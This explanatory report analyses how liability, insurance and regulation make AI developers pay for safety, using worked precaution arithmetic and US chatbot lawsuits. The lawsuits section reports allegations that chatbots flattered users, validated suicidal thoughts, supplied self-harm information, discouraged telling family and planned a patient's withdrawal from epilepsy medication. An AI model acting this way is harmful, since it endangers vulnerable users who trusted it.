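# Liability, insurance and regulation as ways to make AI safety pay for developers

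## How a risk to others becomes a cost to the developer

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Insurance shifts that duty to a company that specialises in bearing risk, in return for a premium. Regulation is a set of rules of conduct that the state enforces, usually with fines or by withdrawing permission to operate. Economists treat all three as answers to the same problem. Without legal intervention, a firm deciding how much to spend on safety does not pay for injuries to people it has no dealings with. This problem is old in mining, shipping and chemicals, and it also arises for companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models. If a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, most of the damage may fall on people who never bought anything from the model's developer.

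An *external risk* is the expected harm that a firm creates for people other than itself and its customers. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss counts as $200 million. To *internalise* an external risk is to make the firm that creates it bear its expected cost.

The definition leaves customers out because the market gives them some protection. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, compares firms that injure their own customers with firms that injure strangers. If customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they add the expected cost of injuries to the price and buy where the total is lowest, which pushes every firm to take the right level of care without lawsuits. If customers know only the average risk in the industry, a firm cannot charge more for being careful, so it takes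 no care. Strangers are even worse off because they pay the firm no price that could vary with its conduct.

A developer has a commercial reason, though an imperfect one, to keep its chatbot from injuring subscribers. Apart from its reputation, it has little commercial reason to protect a hospital that someone else attacks with its model. Competition may weaken even the reputational incentive. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, which covers the most capable ("frontier") systems, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that one company's irresponsible practices can reduce its competitors' incentives to proceed carefully.

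### The precaution model

The standard model has one firm and one possible accident. Let x be what the firm spends on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the harm to society if the accident happens. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Society's total cost is

x + p(x)H

and it is smallest where the last dollar of precaution cuts expected harm by exactly one dollar. The firm, though, has no financial reason to care about H. It minimises

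x + p(x)L

where L is what it expects to pay if the accident happens. If L equals H, the firm's sum is the same as society's, and self-interest produces the right amount of safety. If L is smaller, the firm stops spending too early, at a point where another dollar would still have prevented more than a dollar of harm to someone else. In the simplest version Shavell assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes and that victims can do nothing to protect themselves.

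Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on tougher testing and safeguards before it releases a model, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm to outsiders from 2% to 1%. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million. That $100 million gain to society exceeds the $50 million price, so the developer ought to take the precaution. A developer that would have to pay for the whole harm would take it, because its expected payments would also fall by $100 million. But a developer with $2 billion in assets cannot lose more than $2 billion, so the precaution would save it only 1% of that, or $20 million, and leave its shareholders $30 million worse off on average.

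The *collectable share* is the part of a harm that the firm expects actually to pay, after limits of proof, law, assets and borders. In the model it is L divided by H; call it s. The developer buys the precaution only if

0.01 × s × $10 billion ≥ $50 million

which gives s ≥ 0.5. A developer that expects to pay less than half of the harm will turn the precaution down.

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the expected harm it prevents, which is one half in this example. A $10 million precaution with the same effect would need a collectable share of only 10%, so even the $2 billion firm would buy it. A low collectable share therefore leaves some incentive to take precautions, but firms drop the expensive safety work first.

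Besides limited assets, other obstacles can reduce the share of the harm that claimants can collect. The harm may be impossible to trace to the developer, a statute may bar the claim, or the victims may live where no court can reach the company. These limits multiply. Suppose a firm has $8 billion to cover a $10 billion harm and estimates that claimants would win six times in ten. The collectable share is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the firm refuses the precaution, which it would have taken if only one of the two limits had applied.

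### Negligence and strict liability

The arithmetic so far assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. The more common rule is *negligence*, under which a firm pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug crew trying to move one barge set another adrift while its attendant was ashore, and the drifting barge sank with its load of flour. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a digest of the case, reproduces his formula, under which a party is liable if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the injury (L). (Hand's L is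 H in the notation above.) Strictly, P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution brings about. In the running example B is $50 million and P times L is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent.

One might expect a rule with an escape route to give weaker incentives. As far as care goes, the opposite can be true. Under strict liability the precaution merely makes a payment less likely. Under negligence a developer that takes it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it weighs the $50 million against its entire expected liability:

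0.02 × s × $10 billion ≥ $50 million

and the threshold drops to 25%. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves the general result, that negligence keeps its grip on firms too poor for strict liability to motivate fully. A developer with $4 billion would buy the precaution under negligence, where it saves $80 million, and refuse it under strict liability, where it saves $40 million. The $2 billion developer refuses under both.

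This advantage depends on Shavell's assumption that a careless firm owes damages for all the harm from its accident, including harm that would have happened even with proper care. Shavell assumes this because courts frequently lack the information to exclude that part. If a court did exclude it, the developer would again be weighing $50 million against a single percentage point of risk, and the threshold would return to 50%.

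Negligence is weaker than strict liability at controlling how much of a dangerous activity goes on. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create. In the running example, after the developer has paid $50 million for the precaution, a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm remains, which is another $100 million of expected harm. Suppose releasing the model is worth $120 million, all of it to the developer. Under negligence, the developer's only cost is the $50 million precaution, so it releases the model, although the full cost to everyone is $150 million. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay faces the whole $150 million and holds the model back.

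In principle, a court could find the release itself negligent. Shavell suggests that in practice courts would struggle to determine the right amount of an activity, so they would consider only how a firm carries it out. A negligence rule also misses any part of care that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror; a developer's equivalent might be how closely its engineers examine a worrying test result. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm caused by lapses in this kind of care even if no one detects the lapses.

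But courts make mistakes, and a firm that fears them may spend too much on precautions or stay out of a useful business. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when an activity is worth more to society than to the firm, the state may do better to set safety standards in advance and, in some situations, bar all lawsuits against firms that comply. This argument, which depends on the standards being good, is probably the best economic case for a *liability shield*, a law that protects a firm from some lawsuits, usually if it meets stated conditions.

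Negligence is the default liability standard for AI developers in the United States. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add to these activities and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after its sale. Product law also provides for strict liability, but Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it mainly covers manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, like a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. A dangerous trait present in every copy of a model looks more like a defect in the design itself, and for those most courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, a test close to negligence.

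### What a claimant must prove, and what a court can award

Somebody who sues a developer for negligence has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually the easiest element to establish. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, so the claimant needs no contract with the developer. A developer breaches that duty by falling short of reasonable care. Courts treat violating a safety statute as powerful evidence of breach and departing from industry practice as strong evidence, but complying with regulations is not normally enough to show that the firm took reasonable care. The damage must be of a kind that courts recognise, typically bodily injury or harm to property. Election interference, however serious, does not easily count as either.

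Claims over AI are most likely to fail on causation. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. If she does, the developer can argue that the thief caused the harm, and the case may depend on whether such misuse was foreseeable. Courts vary a good deal in how broadly they interpret foreseeability.

A developer may also escape liability because causation is uncertain. The traditional rule, in Shavell's account, holds a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%. Suppose the developer in the running example skipped its precaution and the $10 billion harm occurred. Skipping the precaution raised the risk from 1% to 2%, so the chance that the precaution would have prevented the harm is exactly 50%. If a court required proof that the omission made the difference, and the claimants had only those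 figures, they would lose and the developer would pay nothing. In real cases, logs, emails and expert testimony may move the probability well above or below 50%. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which a defendant pays damages in proportion to the likelihood that it was the cause. Here the developer would owe $5 billion. A 2% chance of owing that amount is an expected cost of $100 million, which equals the expected harm that the omission added.

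A claimant who wins receives *compensatory damages*, money to make up for the harm suffered. A court may add *punitive damages* to punish or deter. Economists are generally wary of punitive damages, because a firm that pays more than the harm it causes may take too much care or abandon worthwhile activities. Shavell makes an exception for wrongdoers who often escape liability. If claimants succeed against a firm only one time in four, total damages of four times the harm make the firm's expected payment equal to the harm.

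Under that rule, a $10 billion harm leads to a $40 billion award, but a developer with $2 billion could not pay even the original $10 billion. Punitive damages can make up for lawsuits that are never filed or that fail, but not for a developer's lack of money. This is why there is interest in awarding them for near misses, incidents that did little actual harm but could easily have been catastrophic, while the firm can still pay.

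### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the amount beyond its means does not deter it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His industrial example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company may take too little care in running the plant, and it may build one when it should not. Texas oil wells provide field evidence of this pattern.

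The firms that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. Without the precaution, the developer in the example would be charged $200 million for $10 billion of cover at a fair premium, which equals the claims the insurer expects. If it stays uninsured, it expects to pay only 2% of its $2 billion in assets, or $40 million. Four-fifths of the premium would therefore cover harm that the developer would not otherwise pay for.

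Compulsory insurance removes that choice. If the insurer can verify the precaution, it lowers the premium from $200 million to $100 million when the developer adopts it. The developer then spends $50 million to save $100 million, and a $2 billion company behaves like one with $10 billion. If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges both the same premium and covers all the harm, so the developer gains nothing from the precaution. This gives the developer less reason to take care than having no insurance, when it at least stood to save $20 million. Shavell proves that compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right level of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if they cannot.

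Insurance can make the insured less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an analysis by an employee of an AI insurance company, lists ways insurers try to limit it, including deductibles, monitoring and making cover conditional on particular safety practices. These measures outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates in some industries but not in others. Trout also points out that even a rich firm faces a capped loss if it expects a government bailout.

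Other remedies have their own drawbacks. A state can require a minimum level of assets, but that shuts out small firms whose work is worth more than the harm it is likely to do. It can hold a parent company or some other richer party liable, which works if that party has real control over the risk. It can also tax the risk before any harm happens. A tax equal to the expected harm would cost the developer $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, and a firm that could never pay $10 billion could pay either amount. Shavell considers this an advantage of taxes over lawsuits when harm is unlikely but large. But the government has to estimate the probability of harm, and for a new AI model that estimate may be little better than a guess.

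### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when firms know more than regulators about their own risks, because a firm can choose its own precautions and a court need only look at the result, at least under strict liability. The case for regulation is stronger when firms couldn't pay for the harm they cause or might escape being sued, because regulation applies before anyone has been hurt. Administrative cost can favour either. A liability system spends money only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect safe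 firms as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive, and by several estimates that Shavell cites, the liability system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

The main tools fall at different places on these four scales.

| Tool | Who must understand the risk | If the firm could not pay for the harm | How a firm escapes | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The developer; under negligence, the court as well | Deterrence stops at the firm's assets | Victims cannot trace or prove the harm | High per case, but only after harm |
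| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The firm pays a premium it can afford | As with lawsuits, since cover pays only for valid claims | Assessment of every insured firm |
| Fines and audits | The regulator | The fine can be far smaller than the harm | Inspectors miss the breach | Continuous, with or without harm |
| Government purchasing conditions | The purchasing agency | The firm loses future revenue | It does not sell to the government, or hides a breach | Checks on each contract |

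*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion paper by Shavell, finds that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators know too little and some of those who cause harm escape liability or cannot pay. In the running example, strict liability gives the $2 billion developer a $20 million incentive to take its $50 million precaution, leaving a $30 million gap. A $90 million fine for skipping the precaution, with a one-in-three chance of detection, would close the gap, and the developer could pay it. A government contract worth $30 million in profit and open only to developers that have taken the precaution would also close it. In either case, an official must first identify the right precaution, a judgment that strict liability leaves to the developer.

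## The ChatGPT and Character.AI death lawsuits

US courts are working out how the ordinary law of negligence and defective products applies to chatbot conversations. In the first test, in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Since then, dozens of families and injured users, as well as ten states, have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. No court has yet found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, so the accounts of the conversations come from the claimants and OpenAI's replies.

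Most of the people who died were users, so their deaths are not external risks in the strict sense. The cases still matter for external risk because they will help settle what counts as a defective model and what a developer owes to people who are hurt after someone else has talked to one. In a smaller group of suits, someone other than the victim was talking to ChatGPT.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

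Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that her son became obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes her suit as the first to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot. Her lawyers focused on the app's design, including its lack of age confirmation and a reporting mechanism.

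The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case at the outset. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and asks only whether the law would provide a remedy. The companies argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its messages as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims proceed. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes her order, which treated Character.AI as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

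Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court determined the chatbot was a product, while a defence-side analysis on Mondaq treats the question as still open. Her wording supports a reading between these two. Under the ruling, a missing age check can be a product defect, but an idea in a message cannot. Flattery is harder to classify because it comes from a developer training the model to be agreeable but reaches the user as words.

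In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. They settled before the court ruled on whether the app was defective or caused the death. Other developers therefore cannot learn from the case how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

### Raine and the coordinated cases in California

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents allege that it later gave him information about methods, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

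Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Four concern deaths, and three come from survivors who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. The claimants' lawyers say that all eight cases involve GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were using at the time, and that the harm occurred in or after April 2025. They blame several features: a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, constant availability, prompts that keep a conversation going, and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

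On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026), in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, brought twelve suits together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, who can manage evidence and legal arguments for all of them. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it, likely partly because of timing. The order paused every case, including the Raines' suit, which was the oldest, until a coordination judge was in place. OpenAI had separately asked for a stay.

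The proceeding also gives some idea of how much it costs to litigate liability claims. The claimants' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would require sworn interviews with at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. On 24 July, lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). No trial or ruling on the merits had been reported by late November 2026.

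### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability for defects applies to products, while someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence. For decades the law treated software as a service, and courts generally handled complaints about it under contract law, using the agreements that users accept before they start (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). OpenAI relies on that tradition in the California proceeding, calling ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings.

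The opposing argument, that software can be a product, starts from how companies make and distribute it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which discusses social media, says that a typical service involves a direct relationship between the provider and a particular customer, whereas a platform company sends the same mass-produced thing to billions of people. It adds that the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, allows intangible things such as software or electricity to be treated as products when people distribute and use them much like physical goods. ChatGPT fits this description fairly well, though each user gets different words from it.

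A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not end the suits against OpenAI, though National Law Review predicts that it would be dispositive. All of the first eight suits plead negligence as well as strict liability. In the litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a California judge ruled that the platforms were not products but still let the negligence claims proceed. If OpenAI won on this point, the claimants would have to show that the company was careless, and it would avoid paying for carelessness that a court could not detect.

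### Design defect, failure to warn and negligence

**Design defect.** A claimant can try to show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq expect these claims to depend on whether a safer design was feasible. The claimants suggest ChatGPT could have refused all requests about self-harm or ended the conversation when a user was in crisis.

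The plaintiffs' best evidence that safeguards were feasible comes from OpenAI's treatment of copyright. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' allegation that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, made a similar argument in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, under which users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but guidance against giving regulated medical advice has lower authority.

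OpenAI replied that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued, that ChatGPT should not replace medical care, and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. Developers may also argue that the defect is hard to identify because nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. This argument is weaker when the proposed alternative is a separate filter that stops the conversation, since a court can judge a filter without knowing why the model wrote what it did. The court would still have to weigh the disadvantages of such a filter for the many people who discuss medication or despair with a chatbot and come to no harm.

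To prove **failure to warn**, the claimant must show that the company knew or could have known of the risk at the time, that its warnings were inadequate, and that a better warning would have changed what happened. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI relies on its terms of service, in which it forbids users to ask for advice about self-harm and tells them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

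Terms that users accept once and seldom reread are weak warnings, and even according to the defence-side analysis, these claims often depend on how visible, timely and frequent a warning was. The families may find it harder to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. An on-screen notice might have done little for a boy who was already planning his death. A warning to his parents could have had more effect, which is probably why the Raines stress that OpenAI failed to warn parents.

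A claimant suing for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Four of the November suits try to prove breach by alleging that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide. Some claimants use a newer theory, that a company takes on a duty to protect users when it sets up safety teams and publicly emphasises users' well-being. Courts have not accepted the theory in this broad form. If they did, developers would have a reason to make fewer public promises about safety, and perhaps to do less safety work.

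OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that Adam Raine's own unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. A finding that a user shared the blame might only reduce the damages. Each suit also weakens the claim that such use was unforeseeable. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose parents sued in October 2026, died almost eight months after the Raines sued.

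Another difficulty for survivors is that the law may not recognise their kind of injury. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against DraftKings, a gambling company, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A claimant who suffered delusions but no bodily harm might lose there for the same reason.

Claimants in any of these suits will ask for the developer's internal safety evaluations, records of testers' deliberate attacks on the model, and messages about known risks. National Law Review concludes that companies with thorough, documented testing will be in a materially better position. The same documents can hurt a company that found a problem and released the model anyway, so the threat of a suit gives developers the most reason to test when they are prepared to act on the results.

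### When a person acts after a conversation

All three kinds of claim require causation, which is hard to prove when the alleged cause is a conversation. Unlike a brake failure, a chatbot's answer has an effect only through what someone decides to do after reading it, and many courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends another party's responsibility. The claimants must therefore show that the chatbot made a difference to the outcome and that the user's own decision does not break the chain of causation.

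OpenAI contests both points with details about Adam Raine's life. According to its filing, he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that he had increased the dose of a medicine that made his depression worse. No jury has heard these statements, and outsiders cannot check their context because the chat logs are under seal.

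Other causes are harder to argue in the Habib family's case, if their account is right. They say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that over three months ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to the belief that life was suffering. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor. No court has tested that claim.

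Bowen Wan's parents cite a medical examiner's finding of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and a low level of her medicine in her blood. These findings make it plausible that stopping the medicine contributed to her death, but they do not establish that she would have kept taking it if ChatGPT had refused to help. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) rightly notes that neither finding on its own establishes OpenAI's legal responsibility.

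Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a whole group of families could lose their claims. If a design flaw raised the number of deaths among some users from 100 to 150, the chance that it caused any one death would be one in three, so without other evidence all 150 claims would fail.

Families suing OpenAI usually have better evidence than that, because the logs record what the user read and when. Juries may also be more willing to find causation than defence lawyers hope. In a California trial over social media addiction, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions in damages. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, citing substantial evidence that design features had harmed the user regardless of content. Meta has said it expects to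 win on appeal.

### Victims who were not the ones talking to ChatGPT

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her executor sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated Soelberg's delusions, and Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second suit because it overlapped with the first. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to a third party is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The decision was procedural and not a finding against OpenAI.

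Adams's death and mass shootings are both external risks in the full sense. In February 2026 an attacker killed five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Claimants have sued OpenAI over the attack in a California federal court. On 18 November the company argued that it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who must alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss amended suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that established law does not recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

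The general duty of care is much less certain to apply when a defendant is accused of failing to stop or report a violent customer. If the courts decide that a developer owes outsiders no duty in such cases, the collectable share for this kind of harm is zero, and even a developer with $10 billion to lose would gain nothing from a precaution against it.

### The states' claims about deception

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and in June the state sued the company and Altman for product liability and failure to warn. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits, one in each state's courts.

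Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They say it created a false appearance of safety through its non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and its listing of 12 and 13 as suitable ages for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. That count is the part of these suits that comes closest to addressing harm to outsiders.

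A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. The state has to show that the company made statements likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. Consumer-protection laws vary, but an attorney general seeking penalties generally does not have to prove that a misleading statement led to a particular death. OpenAI's best defence may be that many of the statements were aspirations, not factual promises. Defence lawyers already draw this distinction when claimants rely on a company's safety commitments. A drawback of the deception theory is that a developer can reduce this liability by saying less about safety, without making its model safer.

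Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, alleging unfair trade practices, negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. An article on a reposting site, Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), reports that the state based this figure on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. The state still has to prove the sum at trial. The figure is an odd deterrent because it would stay the same if OpenAI halved the risk to each child. Precautions would save the company money only if they persuaded a court that it had not broken the law at all.

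### What the companies changed after families sued

Both companies changed their products while the suits were under way, but the suits were never the only pressure on them.

| Date | Change | Other events at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds pointers to a suicide helpline and new limits for minors | Garcia sues; national press coverage |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas sue |
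| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards | The Raines sue the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI says ChatGPT will not discuss suicide with under-18s, then launches parental controls | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing at which Garcia and Matthew Raine testify |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | California has just passed a law on companion chatbots; seven new suits against OpenAI |
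| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | The California law takes effect; the Garcia settlement |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The coordination order, ten days earlier |
| August 2026 | OpenAI changes sign-up rules for minors, by Oregon's account | Meta settles with state attorneys general |

Thubron attributes several of OpenAI's changes to the Raine suit. He also notes that the company relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month after imposing them. The dates fit his explanation but do not prove it. OpenAI's post of 26 August, published within hours of the filing, described improvements it hoped to make. The company could hardly have devised that list so quickly, so it may have expected the suit or already been planning the work.

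The later changes have other plausible causes. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. From 1 January 2026, California's new law required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, so some companies would have had to act by then even if no family had sued. Companies also retire old models for commercial reasons.

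Users can force changes without a lawsuit, though not always towards safety. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because people complained that it was too flattering. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who missed it.

The strongest evidence that lawsuits mattered comes from the earliest changes. In late 2024 California had no companion-chatbot law, and Character.AI announced its model for teenagers within days of the Texas suit. Even then, the company was reacting to publicity, much of it created by the suits, as well as to possible damages. The suits also helped produce the legislation, since bereaved parents told lawmakers the same stories they had told the courts. The suits probably brought some changes forward and directed attention to minors and suicide. The dates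 cannot show how much of this was due to expected damages, the incentive that the economic model describes.

They also don't show how well the changes worked. Oregon's complaint cites tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families. The institute gave ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases, the replies contained no hotline, named professional or other source of help. Oregon chose this evidence to support its case, but if the result holds up, ChatGPT's answers still had a serious fault after more than a year of parental controls and age checks.

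## Section 230 and the First Amendment as defences for chatbot output

American law gives companies two defences against liability for speech, and either can defeat a claim even when the claimant proves that a chatbot's words caused an injury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people supplied. The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, limits what a court may penalise. It applies to private lawsuits because an order to pay damages is an act of government. If either defence succeeds completely, the collectable share is zero, however rich the developer is.

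### Who provided the information

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service", a term that covers almost every website and app, as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, gives the example of Facebook, where a user who posts a libel is responsible for it and the site's owner, Meta, is not.

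Whether a chatbot's developer gets the same protection depends largely on the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content (quoted in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). Two parties can therefore be providers of the same text, and a company that helped to write it cannot claim the protection just because someone else did too.

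Almost every website does something to its users' posts, so courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* traces this test to a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused the site protection for those answers but granted it for what users wrote in an open comments box. In an example that suits chatbots well, the court said that an editor who corrects the spelling of a libel keeps the protection, but one who deletes "not" from a sentence saying that a man did not steal a painting loses it.

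### Whether a model creates or rearranges

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it will not protect OpenAI when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generated text might fall outside the statute, though remarks at a hearing are not legally binding.

A developer can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer who represents a claimant against Google, answers that this cannot be right when the false statement existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered. A journalist, for example, is still the author of her article even though she learned all its words from others.

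Developers could also argue that the chatbot is itself the other "provider", since they cannot predict its every reply. Volokh objects that a libel victim would then have nobody to sue.

Developers have a better argument when the user supplied the unlawful part. The law professor Jess Miers thinks that developers at least partly create what their chatbots write, but she finds it hard to justify liability when a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got round them. Eric Goldman, also a law professor, suggests that the law may come to treat the model and the user as co-creators, which has no clear precedent.

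Under the material-contribution test, whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's output depends on the kind of output. If a chatbot searches the web and repeats a newspaper's sentence word for word, Section 230 probably applies, because the newspaper provided the information and selecting it resembles what a search engine does. Even then, protection is not certain in every court. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts appeals courts that have protected recommendation algorithms with the Third Circuit, which in 2024 denied TikTok protection for recommending a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child.

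Suppose the newspaper reported customer complaints about a builder, and the chatbot's summary falsely adds that the state has sued him. Only the added claim is libellous, and the model supplied it, just as the editor created the libel by deleting "not". The Section 230 defence should therefore fail. A faithful summary of a false article is a harder case, because the wording is new but the falsehood came from the newspaper. Crowell & Moring treat AI summaries as an open question.

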